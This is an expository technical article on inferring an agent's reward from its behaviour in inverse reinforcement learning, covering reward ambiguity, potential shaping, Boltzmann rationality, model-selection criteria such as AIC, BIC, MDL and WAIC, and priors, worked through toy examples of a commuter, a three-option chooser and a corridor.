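# Complexity penalties and priors in inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour

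## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a penalty is asked to do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal or preferences from its observed behaviour, so that nobody has to write them down by hand (see the survey by Arora and Doshi, 2018). Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat training language models on human preferences as a case of IRL.

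Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is difficult because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. Most methods therefore add a complexity penalty, which lowers a hypothesis's score according to its size or description length, or a prior, which assigns each candidate reward function a probability before any behaviour is observed. How far either can be trusted depends on its purpose.

### States, actions, rewards

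A commuter is driving home. Her state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the position of the car and the colour of the traffic light. In each state she chooses an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, action or transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so the drive earns a discounted total of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. The value V(s) is the discounted total she can expect from state s if she follows her policy. Q(s, a) is the discounted total she can expect if she takes action a in state s and follows her policy afterwards. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher Q than the ones it selects.

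Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward R from a policy, or from a sample of the actions it produces, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a good policy. One reason to infer a reward instead of just copying the policy is that a copy covers only recorded situations, while a machine with the right reward can also plan in situations nobody has recorded. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes the founders of the field calling the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

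However, success at the task is weak evidence that the inferred reward is the true one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but noted that it may never recover that reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that a false reward can be good enough for imitating an agent well, but not for finding out what the agent wants.

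### Why the problem is ill-posed

The commute can be reduced to one junction, where a left turn leads home and a right turn leads to a café. The driver stays wherever she arrives. The rewards per step at the junction, home and café are r_J, r_H and r_C. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying forever in a place worth r per step has the value r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r. The driver turns left every evening. If she chooses optimally, this implies only that r_H is at least as large as r_C.

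Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the general form of this inequality in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the first formal treatment of the problem. Attach rewards to states, and relabel the actions so that the agent's choice in every state carries the name a₁. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I the identity matrix. The observed policy is optimal exactly when

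(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The expression (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the observed policy. The inequality therefore requires the agent's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any alternative action.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequality, because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell pointed this out themselves, and excluding the zero reward does not help much. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) interprets the inequality geometrically, as a cloud of points with one point for each pair of a state and an alternative action. A reward fits if all the points lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself. If the points surround the origin, only the zero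 reward fits. If the origin is on the edge of the cloud, nonzero rewards fit, but each leaves the agent's choice tied with some alternative. If the origin lies outside the cloud, some reward makes the observed policy strictly best. This is the only case in which the behaviour is really informative, but it also has the most candidates, with infinitely many rewards fitting even if all multiples of a reward are counted as the same.

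### The margin and the L1 penalty

Ng and Russell answered with two criteria for picking one reward out of the set. They preferred a reward under which the agent's action beats the next-best action by as much as possible, and they preferred small rewards. In one linear programme:

maximise Σᵢ min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a₁(i) − P_a(i))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁,

subject to the optimality inequality and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. Here P_a(i) is row i of the matrix, ‖R‖₁ is the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the rewards), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. An L1 penalty tends to drive entries all the way to zero, so a larger λ gives a reward function with fewer rewarded states.

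At the junction, with R_max = 1, the quantity to maximise is 10(r_H − r_C) − λ(|r_J| + |r_H| + |r_C|). For any positive λ below 10, the maximum is at r_H = 1, r_C = −1 and r_J = 0. The penalty usefully removes r_J, which never affected a choice. The rest of the answer depends little on the driver's behaviour. R_max sets the size of the numbers, and the margin term makes the driver appear to like home exactly as much as she dislikes the café. If λ is above 10, the best reward is zero everywhere, which is the degenerate solution that the margin term was meant to exclude.

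Ng and Russell call their criteria "natural heuristics" in their abstract, and that seems the right term. Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices that give the linear programme a unique solution. Neither criterion follows from the assumption that the agent acts optimally. A driver, for example, may well have complicated tastes rather than sparse ones.

### Three sources of ambiguity

The surplus of rewards has more than one cause, and more data cures only some of it.

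Some rewards have the same optimal policies as each other. Multiplying R by a positive constant changes no choice. Nor does potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s. Along any drive the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each cancels against its neighbour until only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was. A driver with a reward for arriving home and a driver with suitably discounted bonuses for each street nearer home can thus behave identically. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other transformation may change the optimal policy unless one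 assumes something further about the environment.

Watching the agent learn may not resolve this ambiguity. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a reinforcement learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts from Q-values set by the potential Φ. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. An agent that seems to be rewarded for getting closer to a goal may therefore only have started with Q-values that favour approaching it.

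A separate gap comes from situations the observer has never seen. If no street on the commute ever floods, the recorded evenings give no information about how much the driver minds water. More data of the right kind helps here, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) offers a general framework for earlier findings that behaviour across several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour in one. Without such variety, even a small change in the environment can matter a great deal. Skalse and Abate prove that, for each of the standard models of behaviour, if the transition function changes in even a single state, some of the rewards that fit the behaviour are as far apart under the new transitions as their distance measure allows. This is partly because a transition that never happens can have any reward, and a small change in the world can make it happen sometimes.

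The last source of ambiguity is the agent's own rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word planner for the map from a reward function to a policy, which holds all of the agent's competence and all of its biases. An observer sees only the policy, and for any policy and any reward whatever there is a planner that connects them. Suppose the driver brakes for every pedestrian. Perhaps she wants to spare them and plans well. Perhaps she wants to hit them and reliably picks the worst means to her end. The second story is absurd, but it predicts every braking manoeuvre as exactly as the first does, in this town and in every other, so driving in new places need not expose it. In probabilistic terms, the chance of the policy given the reward is a sum over planners,

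P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p),

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue that a preference for simple planner–reward pairs does not repair this.

### The Boltzmann model

Nearly all IRL methods deal with the planner by assuming one. The assumption of perfect optimality breaks down at the first mistake, so a common substitute is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses each action with probability

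P(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)),

where Q* is the Q-function of an optimal policy and the sum runs over all available actions b. With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimality. The likelihood of a record of behaviour is the product of these probabilities over all the choices in it.

At the junction the two turns differ in Q* by 0.9 × 10(r_H − r_C) = 9(r_H − r_C). If home is worth 0.1, the café nothing, and β = 2, the driver turns left on about 86% of evenings. The zero reward now predicts that both turns are equally likely, so it no longer fits all behaviour, which is a clear improvement on assuming optimality. The other ambiguities mostly remain. Doubling the reward and halving β gives the same 86%, so the scale of the reward is unknown unless β is known. Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q* of every action in state s, so the probabilities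 don't change. The planner is known only by assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that a method that assumes random noise goes wrong when the same mistake keeps recurring, because it interprets the mistake as a preference.

### Two jobs for a penalty

With a likelihood in hand, penalties and priors become the same thing. Write D for the observed behaviour. Bayes' rule makes P(R | D) proportional to P(D | R)P(R), and taking negative logarithms gives

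the R that maximises P(R | D) = the R that minimises [−log P(D | R)] + [−log P(R)].

The first bracket is the misfit and the second is the penalty. For instance, a prior proportional to exp(−λ‖R‖₁) gives Ng and Russell's L1 term. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) took an explicitly probabilistic approach, combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to produce a distribution over reward functions.

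One purpose of the penalty is to prevent overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in a small sample for features of the agent. Set β = 1 and suppose the observer sees five evenings, all left turns. The likelihood keeps rising as r_H − r_C grows, so the unpenalised fit approaches a driver who never visits the café. With a penalty of ‖R‖₁, the fit stops where 5(1 − p) = 1, with p the probability of a left turn, which gives an estimate of 80%. After 500 evenings with 450 left turns, the unpenalised estimate is 90% and the penalised one is 89.8%, so the penalty has little effect once data are plentiful, as it should.

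The other job is to choose among rewards that fit equally well, and here nothing drops out. If R₁ and R₂ give the same probability to every possible observation, then

log P(R₁ | D) − log P(R₂ | D) = log P(R₁) − log P(R₂)

after five evenings and after five million. Compare a driver for whom home is worth 0.1 and the café 0 with one for whom home is worth 0 and the café −0.1. They turn left equally often. The L1 penalty is the same for both, so it cannot decide between them. A penalty on the sum of squares does decide, in favour of a third driver with 0.05 and −0.05. The difference has consequences: open a gym worth 0 across the road, and the driver who likes home still prefers home to the gym, while the one who merely avoids the café has no preference between them.

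Evidence that a penalty reduces overfitting does not show that it picks the right reward from those that fit equally well. The usual test for overfitting is to hold back some evenings and see whether the penalised reward predicts them better. This test cannot separate rewards that fit equally well, because they also predict the held-back evenings equally well. Separating them requires other evidence, such as a simulation whose author specified the true reward, or a new situation in which the candidate rewards predict different behaviour. Statistical scores such as AIC and BIC, which add a penalty for each fitted parameter to the misfit, are based on the fit to a sample and provide no extra information about rewards that tie.

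The two jobs are easy to confuse because one formula can do both. Komanduru and Honorio replace Ng and Russell's programme with a search for the reward of smallest L1 norm that keeps the left-hand side of the optimality inequality at 1 or more, and they give the norm a "two fold role". It favours sparse rewards, in keeping with the idea of simplicity, and it limits the effect of errors from finite samples. The entries of (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹, which multiply R in the inequality, are computed from estimated transition probabilities. If each entry is off by at most ε, the left-hand side can fall by at most ε‖R‖₁, so a small norm helps to keep it above zero. They use this to prove that, with n states, k actions and a strict margin in the agent's favour, a number of samples of order n² log(nk) is enough, with high probability, to return a reward under which the observed policy is optimal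 in the true environment. The theorem is useful against overfitting, but it does not distinguish the driver who likes home from the driver who avoids the café, because the observed policy is optimal under both rewards.

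## Statistical theory: what AIC, BIC, description length and priors justify

Statistical theory is most useful for a penalty's first purpose, preventing overfitting. The standard tools are AIC, BIC and minimum description length (MDL). Each estimates a specific quantity under assumptions that a record of an agent's choices may not meet.

One small example can illustrate all three. An agent chooses repeatedly among options A, B and C. Its choices have no later consequences, so each option's Q-value equals its reward. The agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and in 100 choices it takes A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. Adding the same number to all three rewards does not change the choice probabilities, so an observer can fix C's reward at 0. The observer then compares two models, each a family of reward functions with one or more rewards left free. The sparse model leaves only A's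 reward free and fixes B's at 0. The richer model leaves the rewards of both A and B free.

The best-fitting reward in the richer model is log 6 ≈ 1.79 for A and log 3 ≈ 1.10 for B (logarithms are natural), which predicts exactly 60, 30 and 10. The best-fitting reward in the sparse model is log 3 for A, which predicts 60, 20 and 20. Misfit is −2 log L, where L is the probability of the record under a model's best-fitting reward. It is 179.6 for the richer model and 190.1 for the sparse one. The richer model's misfit can never be higher, because the sparse model is the special case with B's reward fixed at 0.

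### AIC: predicting the next record

Suppose the agent produces a second record of the same length. AIC estimates how badly the reward fitted to the first record would predict the second. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, describe it as the loss on the data in hand plus a correction, and the correction has a simple origin. Let d be the number of free parameters. On the first record the fitted parameters beat the true ones, because the fit has absorbed some noise, and with a long record the gain in log L averages d/2. On the second record the absorbed noise is useless, and the fitted parameters fall short of the true ones by another d/2. So log L on the first record overstates the expected value on the second by d, and doubling gives

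AIC = −2 log L + 2d.

After 100 choices this is 183.6 for the richer model and 192.1 for the sparse one. Lower is better, so the richer reward wins.

The argument rests on several assumptions. The second record must come from the same process as the first, so the agent's policy must not drift. The record must be long compared with d (AICc, a small-sample version, adds a further penalty for short records). The model must be regular, which roughly means that the likelihood has a single peak and falls away from it in every direction. The two corrections of d/2 also require the model to contain the true process, or come close. Takeuchi's information criterion relaxes this last condition, but Ding and colleagues note that it is rarely used in practice because it takes so much computation. *Information Criteria for Deciding between Normal Regression Models* (2013) finds that, for regression with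 Gaussian noise, the proper correction under large misspecification differs from AIC's by an amount that grows with the sample size and may be much larger than the parameter penalty.

### BIC: the probability of a whole family

Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, started from a different question: which model is most probable, given the data? The answer depends on the marginal likelihood, the average probability of the record over all the rewards in a family,

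p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the free parameters and π for their prior. With n observations the likelihood is appreciable only within a distance of order 1/√n of its peak, in each of the d directions. That region has a volume of order n^(−d/2), so the integral is roughly L × n^(−d/2) times a constant. Taking −2 log and dropping the constant gives

BIC = −2 log L + d log n.

This derivation requires no built-in preference for simplicity. The richer model is penalised even if the two models start out equally probable, because it spreads its prior over many rewards, most of which fit the record badly. The shape of π affects only the constant, as long as π is positive near the truth.

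Schwarz proved the result for independent, identically distributed observations from an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the normal and the multinomial, where each model is a linear subspace of the parameter space. The A/B/C example meets these conditions because the rewards are the log-odds of a multinomial and the sparse model is the line on which B equals 0. BIC is 188.8 for the richer model and 194.7 for the sparse one. With eight or more observations, log n exceeds 2, so BIC favours small models more strongly than AIC does.

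### MDL: the shortest code

Minimum description length (MDL) treats a hypothesis as a way to compress the data. An ideal code uses −log p units to encode an outcome of probability p, so frequent outcomes get short codewords. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a reward and then the choices, encoded with the probabilities that the reward implies. The data determine each parameter only to within about 1/√n, so the sender encodes it to that precision, which takes about ½ log n units. With d parameters, the total is about −log L + (d/2) log n, which is half of BIC.

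A finer version avoids counting parameters. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, uses the normalised maximum likelihood code, whose length is −log L plus a complexity term,

COMP = log Σ (the highest likelihood that the model can reach for a record),

where the sum runs over every record that could have occurred. COMP is large when the model could have fitted many different records well. In the A/B/C example it is 2.58 for the sparse model and 4.73 for the richer one. The code has a guarantee that doesn't need a true model at all: whatever the data turn out to be, its excess length over the best-fitting member of the family is the same, and no other code has a smaller worst case.

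The table below adds a shorter record with the same proportions. The code lengths are doubled to put them on the same scale as AIC and BIC.

| | 60, 30, 10: only A free | 60, 30, 10: A and B free | 6, 3, 1: only A free | 6, 3, 1: A and B free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 log L | 190.1 | 179.6 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| AIC | 192.1 | 183.6 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| BIC | 194.7 | 188.8 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| MDL | 195.2 | 189.0 | 22.1 | 23.3 |

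Every score selects the sparse reward after ten choices and the richer reward after a hundred. If the record grows ten choices at a time in these proportions, AIC switches to the richer reward at 20 choices, while BIC and MDL still select the sparse one at 30 and switch at 40.

The sparse reward is selected after ten choices because four choices between B and C, split three to one, are too few to estimate the difference in their rewards, and a poor estimate would predict worse than leaving the difference out. Its selection is not evidence that the agent is indifferent between them. Ding and colleagues show the same effect in a simulated time series in which each value depended on the previous ten. The candidates included the true model, with all ten terms, but it predicted best only with 2,000 observations, not with 100 or 500.

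### What the criteria get right in the long run

BIC is consistent, meaning that if one of the candidate models is true, the probability that BIC selects the smallest true one tends to 1 as the data grow. AIC is not consistent, because it keeps a positive probability of choosing too many parameters, a result restated in *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010). Suppose the agent in the three-option example were indifferent between B and C. A separate reward for B would still lower −2 log L by a random amount. In about 16% of long records, the drop would exceed AIC's penalty of 2 for the extra parameter, and this share would not shrink as the records got longer. Under BIC, the share would be about 3% at 100 choices and 0.2% at 10,000.

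When none of the candidates is true, AIC is better justified than BIC. In a range of regression and time-series problems, the candidate AIC selects predicts about as well as the best one available, a property called asymptotic efficiency. In this case the best candidate tends to become more complex as the sample grows, because more data make it possible to estimate weaker effects. Human tastes probably resemble this case more than the one in which a candidate is true. If so, an observer who watches for longer should expect the selected reward to keep getting more complicated rather than settle at one correct size.

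Like AIC, structural risk minimisation is meant to reduce error on unseen data. It adds to the misfit an upper bound based on the flexibility of the model class.

### When the number of parameters misleads

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in the data they can fit. Cueva simulated noisy valuations of 50 lotteries under two theories of risky choice, each with two free parameters. Expected utility theory represents a person's attitude to risk with a curved utility of wealth, which in IRL terms is a claim about the reward. The dual theory keeps utility linear and represents the attitude to risk with distorted weights on the probabilities, which is a claim about the planner.

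When the dual theory had generated the data, every criterion identified it in about 99% of 10,000 simulations. When expected utility had generated the data, AIC and BIC were right in 48% of simulations and MDL in 99%. Cross-validation, which tests each model on data held out from the fitting, was right in 68%. The dual theory's two parameters bend the weighting curve in different ways, so it can fit the noise in data generated by expected utility. This flexibility is reflected in COMP (5.12 for the dual theory against 1.88 for expected utility) but not in the number of parameters. AIC and BIC therefore selected a biased planner in about half of the simulations where the agent actually had a curved utility.

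The complexity of a family of rewards also depends on the experiment or environment in which behaviour is observed. If the lotteries' payoffs vary little, for example, the curvature of utility hardly changes any prediction, and COMP falls.

Reward functions have a further problem of this kind because some of their parameters are redundant. If all three rewards in the example are free, instead of C being fixed at 0, the fit stays the same but the parameter count d rises from 2 to 3. With 30, 15 and 5 choices, BIC is 98.9 for the sparse model, 97.6 for the richer model with two parameters and 101.5 for the richer model with three. The redundant parameter therefore changes which model has the lower BIC, from the richer model to the sparse one.

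In any sequential problem, potential shaping allows some changes to the reward parameters that leave the policy unchanged. For example, a reward with one number for each state and action has 40 parameters in a world with 10 states and 4 actions. A Boltzmann policy determines only three log-odds in each state, or 30 in all. The other 10 dimensions correspond to the shaping potential Φ, which has one value per state.

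Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix, which records how sharply the likelihood falls in each direction, is positive definite. All other models are singular. Neural networks, mixtures and models with hidden variables are usually singular too. A freely parametrised reward function fails both conditions because of shaping, and so the derivations of AIC and BIC don't apply to it. In place of BIC's approximation, Watanabe's theory gives, to leading order,

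−log p(D | M) ≈ n × (average loss at the best parameters) + λ log n.

The number λ, the real log canonical threshold, describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In a regular model with d parameters, it equals d/2. In the 40-parameter reward, if shaping is the only redundancy, λ is 15 instead of 20, and one could get the same answer by fixing one reference value per state and halving the number of parameters that remain. Other models have redundancies that can't be removed by fixing parameters in this way. Watanabe gives the example of a three-parameter neural network with λ = 3/4, which therefore has the same penalty as a regular model with 1.5 parameters.

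The value of λ depends on the unknown true distribution, but WBIC can be computed without knowing λ. It raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n (0.22 for 100 choices), which flattens the posterior, and then averages the total loss −log p(D | θ) over the flattened posterior. Watanabe proves that the result has the same leading terms as −log p(D | M), whether or not the model is singular. According to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), the approximation error can grow like √log n in singular models but stays bounded in regular ones.

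WAIC is the corresponding replacement for AIC. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, averages predictions over the posterior and computes the posterior variance of each observation's log-probability. The sum of these variances, divided by n, replaces AIC's parameter-count penalty. Shaping directions add nothing to the sum because log-probabilities do not change along them. In large samples, WAIC agrees with Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation. The proof assumes independent observations from one fixed distribution and a technical condition that can fail when a model is both singular and misspecified.

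So WAIC and WBIC can penalise a reward model fairly for complexity despite shaping. But they score the model family as a whole, and they give no reason to prefer one shaped version of a reward to another.

### Priors on individual rewards

Bayesian IRL gives each reward its own score. Ramachandran and Amir, who use the Boltzmann likelihood, assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward without exploring and that its policy stays the same over time. An observer can multiply the probabilities of individual choices, ignoring their order, only under these assumptions. An agent that was still learning could also choose three options 60, 30 and 10 times, but much of the information would be in the order of its choices.

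Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue that the choice of prior should depend on the problem. An observer who knows only the range of the rewards can use a uniform prior. Where most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or a Laplace prior. A Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²) for each reward r, gives a penalty of r²/2σ², which pulls large rewards strongly towards zero and small ones very weakly. A Laplace prior gives the L1 penalty, which pulls rewards of every size towards zero with equal strength. For planning tasks with a few valuable goals, they propose a Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states because, for example, a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure.

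Priors over rewards are claims about what agents tend to want, and a prior is only as good as its claim. The choice of prior matters most when different rewards fit the behaviour equally well. If all three rewards in the A/B/C example are free to vary and the record grows without limit, the most probable reward under a Gaussian prior tends to 0.83 for A, 0.14 for B and −0.96 for C. Under a Laplace prior, it tends to 0.69, 0 and −1.10. Both sets of rewards predict that the agent chooses A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, so only the prior determines whether we infer that the agent likes B or is indifferent to it.

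Many IRL algorithms contain a prior without mentioning one. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the likelihood to exp(βf), where f is any measure of how well a reward agrees with the behaviour, and showed that five earlier algorithms return the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward, the one with the highest posterior probability:

| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
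|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's IRL from sampled trajectories | value of the expert's behaviour minus the optimal value | uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | the same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | the learned policy's advantage on its worst feature | uniform |
| Policy matching | squared distance between the two policies, with a minus sign | uniform |
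| Maximum entropy IRL | log-probability of the observed paths | uniform |

Four of the five algorithms have a uniform prior, so those four differ in their likelihoods, which encode the assumptions about the agent. Algorithms that share a name can also have different priors. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that Ng and Russell's method for a fully known optimal policy corresponds to a Laplace prior, while Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories corresponds to a uniform one. These equivalences show what each algorithm assumes, but they don't justify the assumptions, since almost any penalised fit is the MAP estimate for some prior.

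A posterior does not automatically give a sensible single answer either. Choi and Kim built a chain of five states with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between. One action tends to move the agent right, and the other sends it back to the left end. The expert always heads right. Even with the prior centred on the true rewards, the best policy under the posterior mean reward chose the wrong action in the leftmost state, because the mean averages over many rewards that contradict the behaviour. The MAP reward gave the right policy throughout.

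Choi and Kim's larger test, on grid worlds, shows how much of a recovered reward can come from the prior. With 36 unknown weights and the Boltzmann likelihood, the MAP estimate under a uniform prior was a distance of 4.45 from the true weights. Under the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn those weights, the distance fell to 0.83. The resulting policies performed about equally well, falling short of the expert's value by 0.13 with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian. Comparing the policies' performance would therefore have given an observer no reason to choose the Gaussian prior, even though it recovered the reward more accurately.

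### Predicting choices and finding their cause

Statisticians have long distinguished selecting a model for prediction from selecting one for inference. Ding and colleagues, who draw this distinction, warn that a model may predict nearly as well as possible and yet be a "lucky winner" that misleads anyone who interprets it. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) cites a similar judgement by the philosopher Elliott Sober, that AIC and BIC estimate different things although people treat them as competitors. For IRL, even BIC's consistency is a limited guarantee, because the "true model" in the theorem is the true distribution of choices. If two rewards produce that distribution with two different planners, the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

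Suppose that A is at the top of the menu in the three-option example, and that half the time the agent now takes the top item without looking. When it does look, it is Boltzmann-rational, with a reward of log 3 for B and 0 for A and C, so it picks A 20% of the time, B 60% and C 20%. Overall, it chooses A in 60% of cases, B in 30% and C in 10%. These frequencies match the original record, but the agent now prefers B. The Boltzmann fit still puts A's reward above B's by log 2 ≈ 0.69, with a standard error of 0.22 after 100 choices and 0.022 after 10,000. It also predicts future choices from this menu as well as any model could, so neither a complexity penalty nor a held-out sample would reveal the mistake.

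If the menu is turned upside down half the time, so that C is often on top, the pooled choices are 35% A, 30% B and 35% C. An observer whose model ignores position concludes that B is the agent's least favourite. After 100,000 choices, the estimated gap is about twenty times its standard error and has the wrong sign. In general, as data accumulate under a misspecified model, the posterior concentrates on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the truth, and it narrows at the usual rate even if those predictions are far from the truth.

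With enough data, a better-predicting hypothesis overcomes any of these penalties, because its advantage grows in proportion to n, while AIC's penalty and the logarithm of a fixed prior stay constant and BIC's penalty grows only like log n. Here that helps the observer if the candidates include a model with a position effect, which would win easily after 100 choices. But two such models fit both menus exactly, and they differ on whether the agent cares where an item is placed. One gives the agent a habit of taking the top item, and the other gives it no habit but a reward of log 6 for whatever is on top.

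Real planners have many quirks. If someone puts off an important report until the last evening, a model without procrastination will treat the week of delay as evidence that the report doesn't matter to her. Long plans are especially prone to this kind of error. If a woman saves every week for ten years to buy a house, a model in which she simply enjoys saving correctly predicts every week but the last, and could easily score better than a slightly flawed model of her actual plan. Widening the class of hypotheses creates another problem. With enough data, the best predictor wins, and a sufficiently detailed description of the person's nervous system would predict very well without containing a reward at all.

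One response is to estimate part of the planner along with the reward, with a separate prior on that part. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an expert's beliefs about how the environment works. Their prior favours beliefs that make the observed transitions likely, and a parameter sets how accurate the observer assumes the expert's beliefs are. Without this prior, a high reward and a falsely optimistic belief can explain the same action equally well. They describe the prior as easing this ambiguity "to some extent". How much it helps depends on whether the expert is as well informed as the observer assumes, and the actions alone may not show that.

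## Identifiability theory: choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Even an observer who has unlimited data and knows exactly how the agent turns a reward into a policy cannot narrow the candidates down to one reward. Identifiability theory describes the set of rewards that remains, and the penalty or prior then selects one from it.

### What unlimited data can fix

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an optimal policy reveals the coefficients of the cost it minimises. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, fully answered this question for agents whose choices are partly random. Their agent maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form with β = 1/λ, except that the Q-values also include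 the entropy of later choices. Such an agent eventually tries every action, so a long enough record of its behaviour reveals its whole policy π.

Now pick any function v that gives a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where T gives the probability of each next state. The behaviour fixes the first term and puts no restriction on v, because the policy reveals how Q differs between actions but not how much of each Q comes now and how much comes later. A change of v is a case of potential shaping, averaged over the next states.

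*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved a version of it in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward is also unconstrained in situations the agent never reaches. Shaping adds the same number to the discounted total of every path from a given starting state, and Skalse and Abate prove that no other change to the reward does so. We can therefore infer from behaviour how much better one whole path is than another, but not when along the path the reward arrives.

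### A corridor

A corridor has two states, s₀ and s₁, followed by a goal where the episode ends. In each state the agent can go forward or stay. The discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else. If s₁ has a potential Φ(s₁) = a, and the start and the goal have a potential of 0, the shaped reward is

- 0.9a for going forward from s₀,
- 0 for staying in s₀,
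- 1 − a for entering the goal from s₁,
- −0.1a for staying in s₁.

With a = 0, this is the true reward. When a is larger, the agent receives part of that reward in advance, but it behaves the same way for every a.

For any a from 0 to 1, the L1 norm is 0.9a + (1 − a) + 0.1a = 1, so an L1 penalty does not distinguish between these rewards. The sum of squares is 1.82a² − 2a + 1, which is smallest at a ≈ 0.55. An L2 penalty therefore selects a reward that gives about 0.49 for leaving s₀ and 0.45 for reaching the goal. It splits the reward because two medium-sized numbers have a smaller sum of squares than one large number, a fact unrelated to the agent.

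The difference matters when the corridor changes. Suppose the observer attaches the 0.49 to the action of going forward in s₀, and someone later locks a door between s₀ and s₁. A machine that maximises the inferred reward can push against the door for ever and collect 0.49/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 4.9. A detour to the goal is worth at most 1, even if the observer credits it with the full true reward, so the machine keeps pushing. Under the true reward, pushing earns nothing. It would also earn nothing if the observer had attached the 0.49 to arriving in s₁. But going forward always led to s₁ while she was watching, so she cannot tell from her data which version is right.

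The L1 tie is also fragile, because it depends on how the observer codes the events. Changing the units of a feature can break the tie even though the agent and its behaviour stay the same. Suppose the observer writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, one for each event, and penalises the weights. If the feature for entering the goal takes the value 2 instead of 1, its weight halves, the L1 norm becomes 0.5 + 0.5a, and the penalty selects the true reward. If instead the feature for leaving s₀ takes the value 2, the norm becomes 1 − 0.45a and the penalty selects a = 1. That reward gives 0.9 for leaving s₀, −0.1 for waiting in s₁ and 0 for entering the goal.

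### More agents, more environments, deadlines

Additional evidence can show that the L2 penalty selected the wrong reward. Suppose the observer also sees a second agent that has the same reward as the first but is less patient, with γ = 0.5, and is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. Under the true reward, this agent goes forward 78% of the time in s₀ and 92% in s₁. Under the reward that the penalty selected, it would go forward 86% of the time in s₀ and 80% in s₁. The observer can check which reward is right by measuring these frequencies.

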